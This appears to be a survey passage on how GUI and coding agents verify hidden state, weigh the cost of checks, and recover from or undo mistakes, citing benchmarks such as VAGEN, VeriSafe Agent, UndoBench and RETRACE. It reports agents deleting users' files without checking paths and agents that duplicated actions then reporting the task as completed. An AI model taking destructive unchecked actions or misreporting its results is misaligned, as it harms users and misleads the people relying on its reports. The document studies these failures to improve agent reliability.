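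When two sources conflict about a fact, *SEPM* (2026), a memory system for teams of agents, takes a fresh observation from an authoritative source or a tool instead of choosing a side in advance. The agent's own inference can't settle the conflict. For a GUI agent, this would mean capturing the structure and the screenshot again, as close together as possible. That should resolve a conflict over a clock or a ticker with little extra work. A ghost element or a transparent layer will still be there in the second capture, so the agent has to choose a source based on what it needs to know. The screenshot is the better evidence of what a person would see, but an accurate structure may be the only evidence of what will receive the click.

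## How can an agent check what the screen does not show, and when is it worth the cost?

When an agent can't answer a question from the screenshot or the structure, it needs other evidence. Suppose it has tapped "Place order" in a shop's app and the page has frozen. It can take a probe action, such as opening the order history. It can query the phone for which app is in front, in case the shop's app has crashed. With the right access, it can also bypass the interface and look up the order in the shop's records.

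| Source | What it can establish | Access it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe action in the interface | What the software now shows elsewhere, such as a file in its folder | Only the ability to tap and type | The app may show an old copy of a list, or a new record may take time to appear |
| Device signals | Which app is in front, and which field will receive typed text | An accessibility service or a debugging connection | The right app can be on the wrong page |
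| Direct read of a file, database or programming interface | What the record itself contains | Permission to read the files, or an interface from the developer | The agent may read the wrong folder, or a copy that has not synchronised |

A probe action works in almost any app, but it occupies the interface that the agent needs for the task. *Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) describes a phone agent that had to find the high-priority items in a to-do list. It opened the items one by one to read their details, and had to get through a dialog about discarding changes to close each one. In two of three attempts, the agent used up its ten steps this way.

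Device signals take little effort to check, but each covers only a narrow fact. An agent adding a contact can confirm from the foreground app that it is still in Contacts, and from the input focus where its text will go. Neither signal shows whether the phone has saved the contact. The agent itself can also distort what the device reports. Coati displays its progress in a small overlay, and while that overlay accepted touches, Android marked nearly everything beneath it as invisible. The agent received only 2 of the 63 elements on the screen, compared with 62 once the overlay let touches pass through.

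Reading stored data directly gives the closest evidence of the hidden state, but an ordinary phone app can't open another app's private database. A direct read also requires knowing where the data is stored. Ying and colleagues had to drop a camera task from one experiment because their check searched the wrong folder for the photo. In other tests, they read the results with uiautomator, an Android testing tool, which interfered with the task by suspending the accessibility service the agent used to operate the phone.

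### A folder that was never created

On a computer's command line, an agent can often read hidden state directly with a single command. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini didn't detect the failure and started moving files to the nonexistent folder.

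The AI Incident Database's summary page, *Gemini CLI*, records that the moves overwrote all but one of the files. That fits how the Windows move command behaves when the destination folder is missing. Windows treats the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before it.

*I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* is a first-hand account by Gupta, writing as anuraag2601. Gemini's explanation afterwards was that the command to create a new folder had "likely failed silently". A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, Gemini should have checked the result by listing the new folder before moving any files, or at least after moving the first one.

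Newer agents have made comparable mistakes. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders somewhere else. In both cases, the agent needed to check what the path referred to before deleting anything, because a later check could only show what had been lost.

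Developers get little guidance on checking what the screen does not show. Anthropic's advice for computer use is to ask for a screenshot and a verdict after each step, which only covers results that appear on the screen. Fortune (2026) describes settings in Claude Code that make the agent ask the user's permission before certain actions, but a user who approves the creation of a folder doesn't learn whether the folder exists.

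### Checking from inside the phone

Most phone agents run on a separate computer that controls the phone remotely. Coati runs on the phone as an ordinary app, so its program can record what happens around each action. It works like this when a large model makes every decision:

1. Coati records the screenshot, the accessibility tree, the foreground app and the input focus.
2. The model chooses an action and states the result it expects.
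3. Coati performs the action through Android's accessibility service.
4. A lighter model compares the observations from before and after with the expected result, and gives one of five verdicts.
5. When the agent claims that it has finished, a final audit compares the task's requirements with the current screen, the last screen from every other app it used, and a log of any repeated actions.

| Verdict | Meaning | What Coati does next |
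|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | The expected change happened | Continues |
| FAILED | The action had no effect, or the expected state is absent | Plans again |
| DRIFTED | The agent is somewhere that doesn't fit the task | Recovers from there, or stops |
| UNEXPECTED | The interface changed, but not as predicted | Reasons from the new screen |
| UNKNOWN | The evidence is insufficient | Looks again, without assuming success |

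Coati can distinguish a missed tap from a wrongly opened app, but VeriGUI has to give both the same verdict. The UNKNOWN verdict is the most useful addition for hidden state because it keeps guesses from being recorded as facts.

A log of repeated actions can supply evidence that no single screen contains. In one task, Coati had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. An early version hid one of six and claimed to be finished. The audit accepted the claim because the other five were further down the list, so the final screen looked right. In another run, the agent hid all six, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen could show them all. Coati now logs which items it has handled and whether it reached the end of the list, and with this log it succeeded in all five runs.

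Ying and colleagues tested this set of checks, which they call VerifyLoop, on AndroidWorld with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without it, 9 of 112 claims of completion were false (8.0%). With it, 16 of the 299 claims that the audit accepted over three runs were false (5.4%). The audit rejected another 61 claims, and the agent then solved 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures.

The improvement from 9 in 112 to 16 in 299 could easily be chance. The audit also rejected about 20 claims per run and let five false ones through, but the run without VerifyLoop had only nine false claims. Unless that run had unusually few false claims, most of the rejected claims were probably true.

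The totals show the same pattern. With VerifyLoop, roughly six tasks per run ended in the right state without an accepted claim of completion, compared with about one in the single run without it. Overall success was 86.5% with VerifyLoop and 89.7% without it, a difference that Ying and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. A wrongly reported failure still matters, because a user who hears that an order failed may place it again.

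The audit missed some errors because it uses only evidence from the interface. In two attempts to take a photo, the shutter didn't respond to Coati's taps, but the audit accepted Coati's claim that it had taken a photo because a viewfinder looks the same before and after one. In another task, tapping the end of the brightness slider made it look full but left the setting below the maximum, and Coati failed all three attempts. Reading the photo folder or the brightness setting directly would have caught these errors, which is how AndroidWorld's evaluator found them.

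### A verifier that goes and looks

VAGEN, the system in Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, does make direct reads. It judges whether an agent completed a task, after the attempt has ended, so that developers can reward success in training. It tries cheap evidence first:

1. It reads the task, the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If these settle the matter, it stops.
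2. If they don't, it calls up screenshots from earlier steps.
3. If those don't settle it either, it investigates the computer itself, by operating the interface or by running shell commands and Python code.

The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasons because any false beliefs they contain could mislead the verifier. VAGEN can check, for example, whether an agent bought a book by looking for it on the shop's order page.

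Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on 361 OSWorld desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the judges used that model too. The rates below are approximate, calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall against human labels.

| Judge | Evidence | Failed attempts it catches | Successful attempts it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | The final screenshot | 77% | 27% |
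| AndroidGen | The final screenshot and the full list of actions | 88% | 23% |
| FullTrajEval | The last 15 screenshots and the full list of actions | 76% | 11% |
| ProRe | Mainly probes of the computer | 81% | 9% |
| VAGEN | The attempt first, then probes if needed | 89% | 5% |

Using fifteen screenshots instead of one greatly reduced false alarms but didn't catch more failures. AndroidGen checks each part of the task separately and doesn't investigate the computer. It caught about as many failures as VAGEN but rejected nearly a quarter of the successful attempts. VAGEN did well at both catching failures and avoiding false alarms, partly because it could look for further evidence when the recorded attempt was inconclusive.

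The extra evidence is expensive. VAGEN took 17.4 steps on average to judge attempts that had taken 28.5. Without its tools for investigating the computer, it took 6.4 steps, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. (These two figures use the benchmark's own scripts, which wrongly fail some good attempts, so they are lower than the accuracy of 92.9% against human labels.)

Most of the gain came from operating the interface. Without the shell and Python, VAGEN's accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, but the average check took 2.3 more steps. This is encouraging for phone agents, which rarely have shell access. On AndroidWorld, VAGEN reached 93.1% without either tool.

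The same order of stages would work for checks during a task, and so would leaving the agent's own reasoning out of the evidence. The third stage is harder to use then, because a probe during the task can make the agent lose its place in a half-completed form. Taking 17 steps to check every tap would also be impractical, so the agent would have to ask something much narrower than "is the task complete?", such as whether one folder exists. The rates in the table are for whole tasks, and might be better or worse for a single fact.

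A probe can also change what it tests, for instance if the agent saves a file to see whether the file saves. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues allowed VAGEN only to read, so they could run several checks in a row on one machine without resetting it. They enforced this with instructions and a second model's judgement. For real use they recommend a sandbox with limited permissions, which is safer because it doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

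### Rules that block the wrong tap

Neither system can take back a payment that has already gone through. In 2025, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, built VeriSafe Agent to test actions before they happen. The main example is a request to reserve restaurant R before 7 p.m. today. GPT-4o turns the request into logical rules, of which the first is, in simplified form:

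restaurant = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available = true → Reserve

The sign ∧ means "and", so the agent may make the reservation only if all four conditions hold. The system then works as follows:

1. The app's developer has already declared which facts matter, such as the restaurant's name, and which user actions change them. This takes five to ten lines of code per state, meaning a group of related facts.
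2. A program checks that the rules are well formed. One model translates them back into English, and another compares the result with the original request.
3. When the agent taps a button, code inside the app intercepts the tap and reports what it would change.
4. A program tests the rules against those values. If an ordinary step conflicts with them, the agent gets a warning that it can override, because an agent that needs three apples may have to add them one at a time.
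5. If a critical step such as the reservation conflicts with them, the program blocks it and lists the conditions that don't yet hold.

Because the values come from the app, such rules can cover hidden state. If the developer of an email app had declared the number of selected messages, a rule could stop a deletion that included three ticked emails further up the list. The result of a server request isn't known in advance, so the app has to report it afterwards.

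Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 requests, half of which they had altered so that the recorded actions no longer matched. Its best version, which could use stored rules from earlier successful translations, missed 0.7% of the mismatches and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the correct cases. On 25 hard tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 10 by itself. With feedback from VeriSafe Agent, it completed 13 of the other 15, or 9 when VeriSafe Agent had no stored rules. It completed none of the 15 with feedback from a model that reviewed each action.

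These results depend on good descriptions of each app. The researchers had no source code for these commercial apps, so they described the screens and their changes by hand, and it is unclear whether developers would do this work. Whoever writes the descriptions must also choose the right level of detail, since fine-grained facts cause false alarms and coarse ones leave loopholes. Lee and colleagues advise starting with fine-grained facts and then loosening them. The agent itself also decides which actions are critical, so if it fails to recognise a payment as critical, it gets only a warning that it can override.

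Later systems mostly check after an action rather than before it. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes BacktrackAgent, which detects errors after they happen and backs out of them, and SenseAct, which attaches to each action a condition that should hold afterwards. Coati still checks before critical actions, but requires no work from app developers. Before it taps a button such as Submit or Pay, a model checks whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In one run, this stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three. If the check can't run, Coati taps the button anyway, which seems the wrong default for a payment.

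### When does a check pay?

An agent can't check everything, so it has to compare the cost of a check with the loss the check might prevent. Let p be the probability that a belief is false. Acting on a false belief causes a loss L, and repairing the problem after a check has caught it costs R. The check costs c and catches a false belief with probability d. If the belief is true, the check raises a false alarm with probability f, which costs F, for example in unnecessary repairs. L, R, c and F have to be in the same unit, such as seconds or dollars.

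Without a check, the expected cost is pL. With one, it is

c + p[dR + (1 − d)L] + (1 − p)fF

The agent always pays c. If the belief is false, it pays R when the check catches the problem and L when it doesn't. If the belief is true, it sometimes pays for a false alarm. This total is lower than pL when

c + (1 − p)fF < pd(L − R)

Take c = 2, f = 0.05, F = 10, d = 0.8, L = 50 and R = 10, all invented.

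| | p = 0.10 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, c + (1 − p)fF | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Expected saving, pd(L − R) | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| Does the check pay? | Yes | No |

The two sides are equal at p ≈ 0.077, so the agent should check if it thinks its chance of being wrong is more than about one in thirteen. If L is 5,000 instead, the threshold falls to about one in 1,600, so the agent should check a belief before making a large payment based on it, even when it is nearly certain. The same reasoning applies to Gemini's missing folder, where one quick command would have checked the belief and the loss was a folder of files.

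If d = 0, the right side is zero and the left side is at least c, so the check is never worth making, however large the loss. An example is looking again at the same screen in a case of state aliasing. The saving is also zero if R is as large as L, as when the agent checks and discovers a wrong payment that nobody can reverse. A check for an irreversible error has to come before the action, and close enough to it that the facts don't change in between.

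False alarms can matter more than the cost of the check. Suppose the rates for VAGEN and DigiRL held for single beliefs, with L, R and F as before. A check like DigiRL's would be worth running only when p is above about 0.081, even at zero cost. A check like VAGEN's would be worth running when p is above about 0.069, at a cost of 2.

Once a belief has passed one check, a second check is harder to justify. If p was 0.10 and the first check raises no alarm, p falls to 0.02 / 0.875, or about 0.023. That is well below the threshold for another check of the same kind, even if the two checks make errors independently. A second reading of the same screenshot would probably repeat the first reading's errors.

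At the other extreme, an agent that strongly suspects a failure may do better to redo the step without checking. The loss from redoing is R if the step had failed and F if it hadn't. With the numbers above, redoing has a lower expected loss than checking once p exceeds about 0.43. This makes sense for retyping a name, but not for paying a bill again, because F would be the cost of a duplicate payment.

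The calculation assumes that the agent fixes every error the check catches. In Favreau and colleagues' tests of typed text, the agent later entered matching text after only two of 14 detected mismatches. At that rate, the saving at p = 0.10 would fall from 3.2 to at most 0.46, and the check would no longer be worthwhile.

Developers can estimate p from how often past checks found a real problem, and d by planting errors and counting how many the check catches. The costs are harder to compare between systems. Bai and colleagues say the field has no shared way to account for calls to a verifier, although these can take up much of an agent's time. Their survey cites a study of desktop agents in which reflection, where a model reviews the agent's progress, took 76% to 96% of the time per task. Elsewhere, however, they attribute the largest share to planning, judging and reflection together. MobileUse,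 a phone agent that reflects only when it seems necessary, reduced the overhead of reflection to 10%.

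## Can agents recover once a belief proves false?

An agent that discovers a mistake must correct its belief, restore whatever it wrongly changed, and then continue the task. For example, the agent that deleted q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3 instead of q2a8_banana.mp3 must first recognize that it deleted the wrong song. It must then recover that song, if the app keeps deleted files, before deleting the right one. VeriGUI's recovery scores don't measure whether agents can restore what they changed, because its planted failures never change anything on the phone.

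### Fix it from here, undo it, or start again

| Approach | What the agent does | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forward | Repairs the result from wherever it is now | Knowledge of everything the mistake changed | Side effects stay in place |
| Undo | Reverses its steps with an undo command, the Back button or opposite actions | A way to reverse each step | The screen returns to normal but the hidden state doesn't |
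| Reset and replay | Goes back to a saved starting point and repeats the good steps | A snapshot, and software that behaves the same way twice | Steps that affect the outside world happen twice |

Correcting forward is often enough. If the agent typed the wrong date into a form, it can type over it. When AgentProg lost its contact form, it planned to restart the app and enter everything again, which is a small version of the third approach.

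Full resets are mostly a tool for researchers. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, point out that nobody can reset a live website after each mistake and replaying a long task uses a lot of resources. Browser-control tools can go back a page, but only about 13% of OSWorld tasks take place on the web.

*WebOperator* (2025) describes a compromise for browsers, in which the agent jumps to the nearest earlier page that has its own address, then repeats only the scrolling and form-filling needed to restore the earlier state. It tries this in a second tab first and compares the result with saved snapshots. An action that made a lasting change may still be impossible to undo.

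Restoring a saved copy can also do new damage. In some tests in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), someone else edited a text file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row that somebody had added since.

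### What nobody can take back

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. The agent must be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A message to the wrong person fails the third condition because the recipient may have read it, even if the agent can delete it from the conversation. A payment usually fails the second condition because the shop has to agree to a refund. A refund also compensates the customer rather than restoring the earlier state, since the customer was without the money for a while and both transactions stay on the record.

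*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or plan can't make such actions easier to reverse, and that only changes to the tools can, such as adding a way to cancel. This is right once the action has happened, though a better model should make fewer of these mistakes. *Parallax* (2026) recommends taking a snapshot before any destructive change on the local machine, and asking a person for approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

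### Did the first attempt work?

An agent that retries an action that seems to have failed risks doing it twice. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UndoBench* with agents that call software tools directly. In their main study, the service carried out the request but its reply never reached the agent. The agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but in tasks they could normally do, they recovered from a lost reply only 47% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. These were small Llama models, and current models handle this case far better.

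In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services for billing, email, social posts and similar work. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of cases. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the first one went through as well. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

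Li proves that no amount of looking can fully solve this. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. Either it never runs, or it runs late, at t₀ + δ. Until a late request has run and its effect has become visible, every check returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that completes the task in the first case must at some point send the request again, say within a time T. If changes take a time λ to show up, and

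δ > T + λ

then the agent has seen exactly the same things in the second case, so it sends the request again there too, and both requests take effect. This is state aliasing again, and this time an extra look doesn't help unless it comes late enough.

An agent can wait before repeating a request if it knows how long the first one can be delayed. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes and then checking before any repeat gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

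The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. When every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also recommends keys and describes the risk of duplicates without them as a small window, though Li's figures suggest the window can be quite large.

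A GUI agent usually can't attach a key, because the web page composes the request when the agent clicks. It has to look up the result, wait and look again, or ask the user. Asking worked fairly well in Li's simulation. When the strongest models couldn't look up the result, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases and produced fewer duplicates (13%) than when they could look it up (28% to 31%). The simulated operator always knew the truth, which a real user might not. Agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

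### What counts as a restored state?

Bang and colleagues built an evaluation method, RETRACE, to measure whether agents can put software back into an earlier state. Matching screenshots can hide a changed file, so RETRACE defines a restored state by what happens next. Let T(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s. A restored state s′ is as good as the original state s if

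T(s′, a) = T(s, a)

for the action that came next in the original attempt, and so on for the actions after it.

Comparing complete states at every step would take too much work, so the actual test uses whole tasks:

1. Each agent attempts tasks from OSWorld and from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The researchers keep the successful attempts and replay the same actions three times. They discard any attempt that doesn't succeed every time, which left about 64%.
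2. They choose a step in the attempt as the target and replay the actions up to it.
3. The same model, now with instructions to go off course, takes one wrong action, or up to five in the harder version. The case counts only if the benchmark's checker then finds that the task has failed.
4. The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover.
5. A program replays the rest of the original attempt. Recovery counts as a success if the task now succeeds and the restored screen matches the target almost exactly, with a similarity score of at least 0.99.

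GPT-5.4 got two steps instead of one in the third stage, because it nearly always begins by taking a screenshot.

The replay detects a hidden change only if the change affects the remaining steps or the checker's verdict. If the agent had overwritten an unrelated photo, for example, the restored state would still pass. RETRACE is therefore stricter than a comparison of screenshots, but it can still pass states that don't meet its own definition.

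Twelve people also judged cases where RETRACE disagreed with a simpler method. They sided with RETRACE 82% of the time against a version without the screenshot match, 63% against a version without the replay, and 54%, close to chance, against GPT-5.4 acting as judge. The twelve people agreed with one another only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They were instructed to give most weight to how similar the screens looked, so their verdicts provide little evidence about hidden files.

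### Agents on their own and under instruction

In the first test, the agent continued with its ordinary instructions after the wrong action. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically to operate computers, restored the earlier state in under 1% of cases on average. The table shows how often each agent restored the state on OSWorld in further tests, averaged over three samples of cases.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
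|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't fix the agents' inability to recover. But it would be odd if more time made Claude four times worse at recovery. More likely, it often fixed the error early and then continued the task, as it should. By the tenth step it had left the target state, which RETRACE counted as a failure. These figures show that agents rarely stop at an earlier state of their own accord, but they don't measure how often agents get a task back on track.

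In the second test, the agent had a screenshot of the target state and explicit instructions to return to it. Success rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. Bang and colleagues take this to mean that the agent already had the ability to recover, but ordinary task instructions don't bring it out. That is probably part of the explanation, but the agent also learned that something was wrong, what the right screen looked like and when to stop, which it would have to work out itself in real use.

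Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen gained the most. EvoCUA still scored only 0% to 4.4% on OSWorld's one-error cases under four different settings, though it reached 14% to 20% on Windows. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on attempts that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that imitating successful steps made their small model worse at recovery, but a comparison between unrelated models can't confirm that explanation.

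### Does going back help finish the task?

An agent can benefit a good deal from having the machine restored perfectly to a point before its mistake. Bang and colleagues used a program to do this for 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA had failed. With the same number of retries, EvoCUA solved more tasks from the restored point than from the beginning. The advantage was largest in the first few retries and shrank after that.

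The agents then had to restore the earlier state themselves. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked for errors after every step and chose the point to return to. The agent had up to ten steps to get back there before continuing. Bang and colleagues tested four ways of describing the target to Qwen3.5-9B, with three runs of each. They tested other agents with one of the four, with two runs per agent.

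| Agent and what it received about the target | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, history up to the target | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 44.3% ± 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, summary of that history | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 41.1% ± 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, history up to the error | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 40.5% ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no history | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 40.2% ± 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, summary | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
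| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, summary | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B, summary | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |

Only the first row shows a difference larger than the variation between runs. That result comes from the best of four settings, so the true gain is probably somewhat below 4.9 points. The other differences, including Claude's rise of 1.5 points and EvoCUA's fall of 3.3, could be due to chance. Bang and colleagues conclude that poor recovery can harm an agent. The scores don't establish this, but individual attempts show how it can happen.

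In one attempt to align text on several slides, the mouse pointer happened to be over the right-align button after an imperfect restoration. The agent clicked the button without taking the necessary step of selecting the text first. Bang and colleagues call this spurious perception, meaning the agent fixes on something that wasn't part of the target state.

In another case, the agent was changing a document's font to Times New Roman. The target state had the list of fonts open, but after the restoration a terminal window covered the screen. The agent scrolled down to look for the font as if the list were still there.

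This second failure is a new gap between belief and reality, created by the attempt to close the first. The system is partly the cause. After each recovery attempt, it cuts the agent's history back to the target step and adds a note that the environment has been restored, apparently without checking that it has. The agent therefore resumes with a false statement in its input and without the record that might have contradicted it. It would be safer for the agent to check "the font list is open again" against a new screenshot before acting. The agent should also keep a record of what it tried, because those actions may have left hidden side effects.

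### Two agents designed to backtrack

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks every action and goes back one step if the action looks wrong. A simple rule rejects actions that are invalid or leave the page unchanged. A trained model then judges whether the new page helps with the task. If it doesn't, the agent returns to the previous page and another model proposes a different action.

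On Mobile3M, a large collection of recorded app pages, this raised task success from 48.5% to 54.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the trained judge. The rule added only 0.45 points, another sign that most mistakes change the screen.

The agent still missed most of its wrong actions. It flagged 44% of them and corrected 28% of the ones it flagged, so it fixed about one wrong action in eight. (The paper's higher correction rate of 38.9% apparently includes correct actions that the agent flagged by mistake and then left unchanged.) It also replaced some correct actions with wrong ones, about one for every three it fixed. Each step took about twice as long. Because the pages are recordings, going back takes no effort and always works, so this experiment doesn't test whether the agent can restore an earlier state.

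Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *BEAP-Agent*, argue that going back one step is usually not enough, because an agent often notices a mistake only several steps later. They treat a task as a search through a tree of screens. When a branch fails, the agent uses ordinary clicks and keystrokes to return to an earlier screen. A model called the Tracker checks whether it has arrived. If it has, the agent records the failed path and makes a new plan that avoids it.

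BEAP-Agent solved 28.2% of tasks on real software in OSWorld, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. The difference is about seven tasks out of 369, which could be chance. The agent tried to backtrack in over a third of the tasks, and its Tracker reported success in 65.5% of those cases after an average of 2.7 steps. Those reports are based on what is on the screen, so state aliasing can make them wrong.

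Both systems use models that are now old. BEAP-Agent planned with GPT-4o, and an agent with better judgement might get more out of backtracking.

### Recovery by newer models

Newer models often get back on course without any special mechanism. *How GUI Agents Fail* examines 3,718 attempts by 11 models at tasks on physical phones, and 51% of the successful attempts included a detour or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly an agent returns to a useful path. This may be partly because a strong agent makes fewer easy mistakes, so those it does make are hard to fix.

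Delay makes recovery harder. In tests by Bu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps later.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed attempts at long desktop tasks and located the decisive mistake in each. They then had the same model take over at various points, up to 25 steps after the mistake. The model made three attempts from each point: one without help, one with a warning that something had gone wrong, and one in which it was told the step, the application and the type of error.

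| Model | Normal success on these tasks | Recovery without help | With a warning | With the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

Comparing the recovery rates across hints is more useful than comparing them with the normal rates, because each model had to recover in tasks it had already failed. Telling a model where its mistake was helped about three times as much as telling it only that it had made one, but most attempts still failed. These models therefore have trouble both finding errors and repairing them.

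In one task, an agent had to review a user's subscriptions, write a memo and draft a post. At step 14, it skipped seven payment records and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both the saved memo and the draft. Correcting the draft would leave the memo wrong, and the agent could get the true figures only by going back to the banking app. Across the six models, agents in such cases returned to the application where the error began in only 33% of unaided attempts. When given the location, they returned in 93% of attempts, but they finished the task correctly in only about one in ten of those attempts.

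No model recovered without help 25 steps after the mistake. Hu and colleagues link this to memory, because the agents could see only the last 20 screenshots and the mistake had dropped out of view. The explanation is plausible, but judging by the percentages, Claude had only seven cases at 25 steps and Kimi ten. Claude had recovered in two of 11 cases at 20 steps, so failing in all seven would not be surprising even if its underlying recovery rate had not suddenly dropped.

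Training on recovery helps with shorter delays. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries from agents' own errors, and its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%. Its success rate on tasks from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on error-free demonstrations raised clean-start success to 13.8% but left recovery at 0.35%.
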